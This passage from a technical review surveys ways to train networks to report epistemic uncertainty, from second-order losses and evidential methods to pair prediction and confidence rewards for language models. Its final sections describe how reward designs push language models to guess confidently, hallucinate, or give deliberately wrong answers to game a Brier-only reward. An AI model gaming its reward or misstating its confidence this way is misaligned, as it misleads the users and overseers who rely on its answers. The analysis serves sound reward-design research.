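The natural next question is whether some other loss would work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order distributions. Suppose that Q correctly represents what is known about the probabilities, but the network reports R. If L(R, y) is the loss when label y occurs, the expected loss is

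Σ q(y) L(R, y), summed over the labels y,

where q(y) is the average probability that Q gives to y. A proper loss makes R = Q one of the best reports, and a strictly proper loss makes it the only best report.

The formula depends on Q only through its average probabilities. The Dirichlet distributions (3, 1) and (300, 100) both average 0.75, so any given report has the same expected loss under both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no loss that compares a second-order distribution with a single label can be strictly proper.

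The 2023 theorem is worded more strongly and rules out even proper losses in two cases. The first is a nearly continuous loss that ranks reports only by the average probability they give to the observed label. The second is a loss that sometimes ranks a report with a lower average probability for that label as better, which a penalty on narrow distributions can cause. The second case also requires a further condition on the loss for the other labels.

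The claim about ranking by average probability goes too far. With two classes, the Brier score of a report's average probability fits the description but is still proper, because R = Q is always among the best reports, tied with every other report that has the same average. The conclusion about strictly proper losses still holds, and it is the one that matters for training, because a loss with such ties does not push the network toward the right spread. The published version of *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* says that its theorems do not completely rule out a suitable loss, but that they cover the losses proposed up to then.

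The limit applies to losses computed from one label at a time, not to training signals that use several labels for the same input. A network can still learn aleatoric uncertainty, because ordinary proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the network reports.

### How far the outputs are from a reference

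To judge whether a network reports the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, we need a reference to compare it with. Jürgens and colleagues propose the distribution of predictions we would get by drawing many new training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. The spread of these predictions for an input shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the observed share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.22 across sets of 4 tosses and 0.022 across sets of 400.

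Their analysis covers classification, regression and counts, for both methods that average the loss over Q and methods that score Q's mean. They also ran experiments with one-dimensional inputs. The simplest kind of network they consider has two outputs, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over two classes. They conclude from both the theory and the experiments that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

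This conclusion is about the size of the reported uncertainty, whereas detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data to label only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that many papers report good results on such tasks. Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reach a similar view through their own theory and tests on real datasets. They interpret evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which can work well even when their uncertainty estimates are poor. Accounting for uncertainty about the model itself improved the methods but took more computation.

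### Evidential outputs as a heuristic

Nis Meinert and colleagues defend evidential learning on similar grounds, as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) adopt this defence in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* for a network that predicts clicks on search results. To get the probability of a click, the network multiplies the chance that the user looks at a position by the chance that the item there is attractive. Different combinations can explain the same clicks, so the network outputs a distribution for each factor.

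Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis prove that their own loss also has an optimum with all the mass on single points. In their experiments, the network still captured epistemic uncertainty on data it had not seen. The optimum assumes that training can fit every distribution perfectly, but real training stops earlier, often penalizes narrow distributions, and uses the same weights for many inputs. These factors can produce a useful uncertainty ranking, but the loss doesn't guarantee one, and changing any of them can change the size of the uncertainty.

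### Counts from feature density

Posterior Networks, or PostNet, which Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, take the counts from the density of the training data. The network maps an input to features z, and a density model for each class estimates how common such features are in that class. The parameter for class c is roughly

α_c = 1 + N_c p(z | c),

where N_c is the number of training points in the class. If there are 5,000 training pictures of cats and the density at z is 0.01, the cat class gets 50 extra counts. Far from all the training data, every parameter is close to 1 and the distribution is nearly flat.

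This answers part of the objection. The formula now includes the number of training points, and a density must integrate to one, so the model cannot assign high counts everywhere. The formula resembles Williams and colleagues' effective number of nearby points, N p(x) V(x).

However, the volume V is missing, and since density has units of one over volume, multiplying it by a number of points does not give a true count. If the network halved every feature value in a 10-dimensional feature space, the density and the extra counts would both rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 without any new data. The loss is still an average over Q with a penalty on narrow distributions, so the objection still applies to how the network sets this scale. Feature collapse would also give unfamiliar inputs high counts. These weaknesses may have contributed to PostNet's poor results on ImageNet.

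### Training towards a constructed reference

In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) start by defining what the second-order output should be. They use possibility theory, which rates how compatible each hypothesis is with the evidence. The best hypothesis gets a rating of 1, and the ratings need not sum to 1, so rating every hypothesis 1 represents complete ignorance.

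Each setting of the network's weights is rated by how well it fits the training data. A prediction p for an input x then gets the rating of the best-fitting network that outputs p for x. For a coin, the rating of p is the probability of the tosses under p divided by their probability under the best p. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, p = 0.5 has a rating of 0.59. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, its rating is about 2 × 10⁻²³. This reference therefore distinguishes the two cases, which a loss on single labels does not.

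Computing it for a real network would require retraining the network for every possible prediction at every input. Ni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a large network can fit any output at one training point without doing worse on the others. The fit to the other points then doesn't affect the rating of p at a training point, which becomes proportional to the probability that p gives to that point's label.

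Ni and colleagues supported the assumption with an experiment on CIFAR-100. Giving one photograph a random label and fine-tuning the network to fit it changed the total loss on the other photographs by about 0.25, out of about 320. But the approximation also removes the neighbours from the reference, so a photograph with thousands of close matches gets the same kind of target as one with none. A fair coin has a rating of 0.5 after one toss that lands heads. Ni and colleagues note that two identical inputs with conflicting labels would need a joint target, but treat this as a rare exception.

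The network outputs one parameter α for each class, as in evidential learning, and these parameters define a possibility function instead of a probability distribution. At each step, training finds the prediction whose rating most exceeds the reference and lowers that rating. This alone could make the function arbitrarily narrow, so the loss includes a regularizer, the sum of the squared parameters of the wrong classes. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by α₀.

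On a collection of bird photographs, removing the regularizer lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.72 to 0.54, and accuracy from 56% to 50%. The table compares the full method with others on the same detection measure.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Detecting SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, 2019 version | 85.5% | 0.654 | 69.9% | 0.679 |
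| Evidential classification | 83.6% | 0.791 | 45.9% | 0.562 |
| PostNet | 88.5% | 0.823 | 54.7% | 0.549 |
| Possibilistic training | 92.0% | 0.917 | 70.9% | 0.733 |
| Ensemble | 93.8% | 0.869 | 75.5% | 0.751 |

Possibilistic training clearly beats the three older second-order methods and comes close to the ensemble while using only one network. Some of its lead over the older methods may reflect how well the networks learned the task itself, since the evidential network classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-100 photographs correctly.

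The method also worked for a language model. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice science questions, then tested whether its uncertainty could identify questions from three other collections. The method's AUROC was 0.90 on the hardest science collection, compared with 0.77 for evidential classification, 0.61 for an ensemble and 0.60 for ordinary training. Calibration error fell from 0.113 with ordinary training to 0.031.

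Ni and colleagues also tested more than ranking by varying the number of CIFAR-100 training photographs. As the number increased, the epistemic uncertainty from possibilistic training fell steadily, while that from evidential classification sometimes rose. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the approximate target at each training point doesn't depend on the number of other points. The fall must therefore come from the weights that the points share and from the regularizer, so the uncertainty isn't guaranteed to shrink at the right rate.

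## Finding a training signal for the network's own ignorance

A loss on single labels cannot distinguish 3 heads in 4 tosses from 300 in 400. Evidential classification uses such a loss, and in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests it consistently did worse than an ordinary network at choosing which predictions to reject. More informative training signals include errors on held-out inputs, several labels for the same input, an arbitrary function the network has to imitate, and a record of how predictions changed as data arrived.

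### Learning from held-out errors

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk. This is the network's expected loss at an input, minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. For squared error, the expected loss is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²,

where σ² is the noise variance, f is the network's prediction and μ is the true mean. The second term is the excess risk.

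Excess risk includes errors from a model of the wrong form, such as one that predicts a constant for a square where the temperature rises steadily. The variance of plausible predictions misses these errors because such models would agree with each other in an ensemble.

DEUP has four steps:

1. Train the main network.
2. Compute its loss on each point in a held-out set.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict those losses.
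4. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

The held-out set is essential because a network's errors on its training points are too small. Suppose a model predicts the average of the readings in a square, and each reading has a noise variance of 0.04. The table gives the expected squared error on the readings the model averaged and on a new reading, before and after subtracting the noise variance.

| Readings averaged | Error on those readings | Minus noise | Error on a new reading | Minus noise |
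|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0396 | −0.0004 | 0.0404 | 0.0004 |

Errors on new readings give the correct value, 0.04/n. Training errors are lowest where the model has the least data, so an error predictor trained on them would learn the reverse of the correct ranking.

The noise must be estimated separately. If the outcome has no noise, the estimate is zero. If an experimenter can repeat a measurement at the same input, the variance of the repeats provides an estimate. If neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues subtract nothing and treat the predicted error as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This can still rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty if the noise is about the same everywhere. Otherwise, a data-collection program using the ranking would keep returning to the noisiest inputs.

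### Why the error predictor needs the density

A program that chooses its own experiments keeps adding data and retraining the main network. The network's error at an input may be large before the program runs an experiment there and small afterwards. An error predictor given only the input would have to predict both values from the same information.

Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor facts about the current dataset, such as the estimated density of training points at the input, the variance of an ensemble or similar model there, and whether the input is already in the training set. The error predictor can then learn a general relation, such as "errors are large where density is low", and apply it after the dataset changes. In their tests, the input alone was not enough, and adding it to the other features helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

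This setting also needs no separate held-out set, because each new point is unseen when it arrives. The program records the network's error on the point before adding it to the training data. To get started, the program can repeatedly hide part of the initial data, train the network on the rest and record the errors on the hidden part.

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using images of house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar inputs. They hid whole classes from the classifier when collecting errors, so the error predictor learned from unfamiliar objects without seeing any house numbers. The predictor's inputs were a density estimate and the variance from DUE, a method related to SNGP. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and the classifier's actual loss, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers.

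| Method | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP improved only modestly on the variance estimate it used as an input, and training it took about as much computation as training five networks. On a task of predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, ensembles and dropout sampling consistently underestimated the errors, while DEUP's estimates had the right order of magnitude.

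DEUP's error predictor is separate from the main network, so it is outside analysis. An engineer could instead train an extra output of the main network to predict the same errors, and that output would be a trained report.

### When predicting the loss adds anything

A classifier already implies an estimate of its own loss. If it gives an event probability p, and p is correct, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows when a trained loss predictor can beat this estimate.

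Suppose a medical classifier outputs 0.7 for two equally large groups of patients. The condition is present in 90% of one group and 50% of the other, so the classifier is calibrated overall. Its output implies an expected squared error of 0.21 for every patient, but the actual averages are 0.13 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. A loss predictor that can identify the groups will estimate these errors better than the classifier does. But the same information could improve the classifier itself, which should output 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

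Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general for classifiers with two classes. The relevant property is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup that a chosen set of tests can pick out. Let A be the largest improvement that a class of loss predictors achieves over the classifier's own estimate, measured in squared error. Let M be the multicalibration error for a matching set of tests. Then

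A/2 ≤ M ≤ √A′,

where A′ is the largest improvement for a slightly wider class of loss predictors. A useful loss predictor therefore reveals a subgroup on which the classifier is miscalibrated, and such a subgroup makes a useful loss predictor possible.

When a classifier outputs 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whichever label occurs. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, even if it is badly miscalibrated. For this reason, the matching tests give less weight to miscalibration near 0.5.

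Experimental results on credit-default and bank-marketing records fit the theorem well. Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's calibration error on its worst subgroup was larger. For well-calibrated classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

Suppose a network has one output for its prediction and another for its loss. If the loss output still estimates the loss much better than the predicted probabilities do at the end of training, that is a sign that the prediction output isn't fully trained. The loss output may still help during training by revealing where the predictions are miscalibrated. A loss predictor can also have a lasting advantage if it uses information that the classifier lacks, such as a doctor's notes when the classifier sees only the X-ray.

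The result is compatible with DEUP's success on house numbers. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles is likely to be miscalibrated on house numbers, so an error predictor has room to help. It may have much less room on familiar inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to abstention, where the gap between a classifier and an ideal one depends on how well the classifier can predict its own mistakes.

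### Predicting two answers at once

Held-out losses still combine noise with ignorance. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) separate the two by collecting two independent labels for each input and training the network to predict the pair.

Suppose one network has learned from fair coins. Another has learned from coins that look identical but have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both give heads a probability of 1/2. For two tosses of the same coin, the first network should give two heads a probability of 1/4. The second should average p² over all the possible biases, which gives 1/3. The difference is

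1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12,

which is exactly the variance of the unknown bias. This works for any distribution of biases, because the variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p.

The network can also calculate the variance one answer at a time:

P(heads) × [P(heads again, given heads) − P(heads)].

For the unknown coin, one head raises the probability of another to 2/3, so the formula gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12. For the fair coin, the first toss doesn't help predict the second, so the variance is zero. Johnson and colleagues call using the first answer to predict the second "cheating", and the amount of cheating measures how much the network still had to learn.

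Training needs only ordinary cross-entropy, with each pair treated as a single label. The theorem against second-order losses does not apply to pairs. The Dirichlet distributions (3, 1) and (300, 100) both give heads a probability of 0.75, but the probability of two heads is 0.600 under the first and 0.563 under the second.

Johnson and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs is equivalent to what they call second-order calibration. This means that among inputs the network treats alike, the average true probability matches its prediction, and the variance of the true probabilities matches the variance it reports. The resulting guarantee holds whatever the shape of the true function. For example, if a network calibrated this way gives a group of coins a 0.5 probability of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

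The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The network had to predict the share of people who chose each label. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares the variance each method reported with its actual squared error, both summed over classes.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
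|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential classification | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its reported variance did not change. Pair prediction's estimates were much closer to the actual error in both versions, on average and within groups of similar predictions. The method did not reduce accuracy.

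### Pairs of written answers

Pair prediction also works for text, where a correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Johnson and colleagues divide the probability of an answer by its probability after the network has seen that answer once. Suppose a network assigns each of ten digits an equal chance of being correct and always answers with the digit alone. Each digit has a probability of 0.1 at first and 1 after the network has seen it, so the ratio is 0.1, which is also the chance that the digit is right.

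Researchers trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. When asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. This rose to 3.2% when the model had already seen that statement as the first of the pair, so the ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.25. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of the model's answers that the true source would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. This bound usually held in the experiment, and filtering answers by the ratio let through false statements at a similar or lower rate than the other filters tested.

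The method sometimes failed when the first answer was malformed. The ratio should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

Another experiment trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, one expert's path helped predict the other's, so routes across the lake had low ratios. Discarding routes with low ratios left only those around the lake.

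### What counts as a second label

The two labels must be independent draws for the same input. If an engineer copies each label to make a pair, a network trained on fair coins will learn that two heads occur half the time. It will report a variance of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is the total variance of a toss. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a pair predictor trained on one label per input can estimate only total uncertainty. It also extends pair prediction to quantities, using the correlation between the two predicted values.

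With small datasets, a pair predictor can overfit. Some of the networks trained on CIFAR-10H reported negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a small penalty. For tasks with two classes, they also correct the variance using held-out pairs. If the network outputs q, the true probability is p and the labels are 0 or 1, then the product

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

has an average of exactly (p − q)². For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is 0.16, whereas the squared error on one label averages 0.25 because it includes the noise. The correction scales up the reported variance if these products show that it is too small, and the resulting guarantee holds even for a miscalibrated network. Such products could also serve as targets for DEUP's error predictor, which would then need no separate noise estimate.

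These guarantees cover new inputs drawn from the same source as the pairs, but not a photograph of a kind missing from the training data.

### More than two labels

Two labels per input reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) extends the idea to k labels. In its main example, a network gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. One doctor's opinion per scan cannot distinguish these cases, but two can, because the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

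A network is higher-order calibrated if it outputs the correct mixture of label probabilities for the inputs it groups together. If every scan in a group has a true probability of 50%, the correct output is 50% for every scan. If half the scans have a true probability of 0% and the other half 100%, the correct output is an equal mixture of 0% and 100%. When a network is calibrated in this way, the aleatoric term of the entropy formula equals the average true noise in the group, and the epistemic term measures how much the true probabilities differ within the group.

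An engineer can train a network to predict sets of k labels, or can take an already trained classifier, group inputs with similar predictions, and record the proportion of each label for each input in a group. The output for any input in that group is then the full collection of recorded proportions.

Calibration on sets of k labels guarantees only that the predicted mixture is within c/(2√k) of the true one, where c is the number of classes. For two classes, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires 100 labels per input. But two labels per input are enough to estimate the average noise if noise is measured by p(1 − p), because its average depends only on the averages of p and p².

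The number of inputs needed also grows quickly with the number of labels per input. With ten classes, the proven bound for reaching an error of 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 8,200 inputs per group for sets of two labels, and about 13 million for sets of ten. In practice, far fewer may be enough. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used 5,000 photographs divided into 100 groups, and estimates of the noise kept improving as they used more than two labels per photograph. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people recognized easily despite an odd angle or close crop, while those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

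Many kinds of data do not allow repeated labels. A patient's illness, for example, has only one outcome. Repeated labels are easier to get when a small network is learning to imitate a large one, because the large network can generate as many answers as needed.

### Learning an arbitrary function

Some signals need no labels. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses two networks with the same design. One, the target, keeps its random starting weights, while the other learns to match the target's outputs on the training inputs. The second network's squared error on a new input then measures that input's novelty. This error is available for any input because the target always gives an output.

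The earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why this works. Suppose the target and the predictor both start with random weights of variance 1, and the only training input is (1, 0). The predictor learns the target's w₁, but training doesn't change its own w₂ because x₂ is 0. The predictor's error is therefore zero at (3, 0). At (0, 1), the error is the difference between two random weights, so its expected square is 2. Half of this is 1, the full prior variance at an input the data give no information about.

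*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same relation holds for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of networks with the same design. A predictor with K outputs behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 networks. With a specially constructed target, the errors instead follow the distribution that exact Bayesian inference would give.

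However, infinitely wide networks do not learn features. In that limit, outputs that share all their hidden layers are statistically independent, which need not be true of ordinary networks. The random target also has no connection to the task, so a change in an irrelevant input, such as the temperature on a distant planet, can raise the error as much as a change in a relevant one, such as a blood test. And if the predictor learns to match the target everywhere, the error vanishes on unfamiliar inputs too.

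Orthonormal certificates, which Natasa Tagasovska and David Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, use zero as the target. The method trains several functions of the network's features to output zero on all the training data, under a constraint that keeps the functions different from one another and prevents them from being zero everywhere. A large output marks a new input as unfamiliar. For example, if every training input has x₂ = 0, the function x₂ is a valid certificate, and it outputs 5 at the new input (1, 5). A certificate cannot detect that this input is unfamiliar if the network's features have discarded x₂.

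### Imitating an ensemble

Epistemic neural networks, introduced by Ian Osband and colleagues in 2021, add a small network called an epinet to an ordinary one. The epinet receives information about the input and a random number or vector called the index. It combines a fixed random network with a trained correction, and its output shifts the main prediction. Each index acts as one member of an ensemble, and the spread of predictions across many indices is the uncertainty estimate. The correction learns to cancel the random shifts that would spoil predictions near the training data, but it may leave them in place elsewhere.

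On CIFAR-10H, Johnson and colleagues found that an epinet estimated a variance of 0.015 when the actual squared error was 0.071. On the harder version, it estimated 0.087 when the error was 0.163. Unlike the ensemble's estimate, the epinet's rose on the harder version, but it was still only about half the actual error there.

A network trained to imitate an ensemble can also inherit the ensemble's limits. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) divide epistemic uncertainty into how much predictions would change with a different sample of training data and how much they change with the random starting weights and the order of the data. Ensembles that train every member on the same data capture only the second part. Jain and Bates estimated both parts by training ensembles on many reweighted versions of one dataset, and the second was usually larger. This helps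 explain why ensembles work well, but neither part includes errors that every network makes in the same way.

### Predicting how an answer will change

A network could also learn to predict how much its answer would change with more training data. An engineer would record the network's predictions after training it on part of the data, record them again after training it on more, and use the size of each change as a training target. This target reflects information from the whole dataset instead of a single label, so the theorem against second-order losses does not apply to it.

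The target has to be the size of the change, because its direction should be unpredictable. If a network could tell that more data would raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. For exact Bayesian inference, the expected squared change equals the fall in the variance due to ignorance. In the thermometer example, going from four readings in a square to eight gives

1/101 − 1/201 = 0.0049,

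or about half of the original variance of 0.0099. Unlimited readings would give all of it. When data are plentiful, doubling the predicted squared change from twice as much data would therefore estimate the full variance.

Ordinary training does not follow Bayesian inference, and this could bias the estimate. Retraining from new random weights changes predictions even when the data stay the same. A network that barely responds to new data would appear to have little left to learn. For example, the model that predicts a constant temperature across a square would predict almost no change, despite its large errors at the edges. The engineer can observe changes only up to the full dataset, so the network must extrapolate to predict the effect of more data.

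Two of the methods above come close to this proposal. DEUP records the error on each new point before learning from it, but its target is that error, not the change in the prediction. Pair prediction measures the change that one more label for the same input would cause. After one flip, the probability of heads for the unknown coin moves from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. Neither method tests whether a network can learn to predict, without bias, the effect of a larger dataset.

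### Matching the signal to the data

| Data available | Suitable signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per input and a held-out set | Held-out errors | Expected loss, or excess risk if the noise is known | A wrong noise estimate passes for ignorance |
| Data that arrive over time | Errors on new points, with density as an input | Expected loss as the dataset grows | The density estimate needs a suitable feature space |
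| Two independent labels per input | Pair prediction | Variance of the true probabilities among inputs treated alike | No guarantee for unfamiliar kinds of input |
| Many labels per input, or a large network to imitate | Higher-order calibration | Full mixture of true probabilities in each group | Data needs grow quickly with the number of classes and labels |
| Inputs without labels | Random targets or certificates | Distance from the training data | Novelty may be irrelevant to the task |
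| Predictions saved from training on smaller datasets | Predicted change | What more data of the same kind would teach | Errors that more data would not fix remain hidden |

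## Training a language model to state its confidence

A language model can write its confidence beside its answer, as in "Canberra, 90%". When a program can check the answer, each attempt gets a label z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a proper scoring rule, this label is enough to train the stated confidence, c, towards the probability that the answer is right. The theorem against second-order losses does not apply here, because the model outputs a single probability.

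That probability can reflect noise as well as ignorance, but most questions in this research have fixed answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model's written answer to such a question is either right or wrong. The stated probability then reflects only what the model cannot work out with its available knowledge and computation.

### Why rewarding right answers favours guessing

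Engineers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training adjusts its answers, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens of the better-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and other checkable tasks, the usual reward is z.

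With this reward, an answer receives the same amount whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence, so the reward doesn't train the stated confidence, c. The reward also favours guessing. An answer with a probability p of being right receives p on average, while "I don't know" receives 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right receives more on average than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give zero points for both abstentions and wrong answers. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, the one that abstains on the other 40 scores 60. The one that guesses and gets 4 more right scores 64, despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh all the benchmarks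 that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some false statements to pretraining. Its bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model can't work out a missing birthday from other people's birthdays.

Damani and colleagues measured how the usual reward affects stated confidence by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

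### Early supervised methods

Researchers first tried supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of the confidence it should state. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence for a question and answer, with measured accuracy as the target. The same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether an answer was true or false and used the probability each model assigned to "true" as its confidence. In 2024, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to assess their own answers when asked, and to refuse when their uncertainty was high.

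Supervised confidence targets reflect the accuracy of the model that produced the answers, so they go out of date if later training changes which questions the model gets right. Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so its stated confidence can adjust as its accuracy changes.

### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence. The reward is

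z − (c − z)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

The best report is therefore c = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With accurately reported confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

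The first term of the reward is essential. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns −0.25 on average if the model states 50% confidence, while an answer certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states 0% confidence. The model would therefore do best by giving wrong answers. Under RLCR, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the 50% answer earns 0.25 on average.

The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. The other tasks are six collections of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier is a second model of the same size, which Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

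| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks it did better than the alternatives, but its ECE of 0.21 was still large.

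Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its outputs shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the correctness reward lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also checked whether the confidences were consistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to at most 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks, where the model could be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

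Lee and Lee (2026) later found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained three models on mathematics in *RL-ARC*. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on problems similar to the training set from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The proof for RLCR describes the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach.

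Lee and Lee's own method has the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of (c − r)² from the reward for a right answer and a multiple of r² from the reward for a wrong one. On unfamiliar tasks, this lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.16, 0.22 to 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.19 for the three models. However, the extra terms give honest reporting a slightly lower expected reward than understating confidence. If both multiples are 1 and the true probability is 70%, the best c is 58%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps overconfident models.

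### Rewards that a model can game

The problem with the Brier term alone also affects some rewards that do include a bonus for right answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out when this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

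- Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability must give the highest average reward.
- The average reward for honest reporting must rise with the probability of being right, so that the model gains by trying its best.

The third condition only needs to be checked at confidence near 0, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. When the model reports its confidence honestly, a tiny change in c has no effect on the average reward, so a small rise in p changes the average reward only by replacing some wrong answers with right ones. The rate of change is f(p) − g(p), which grows with confidence by the first condition and is therefore smallest near 0.

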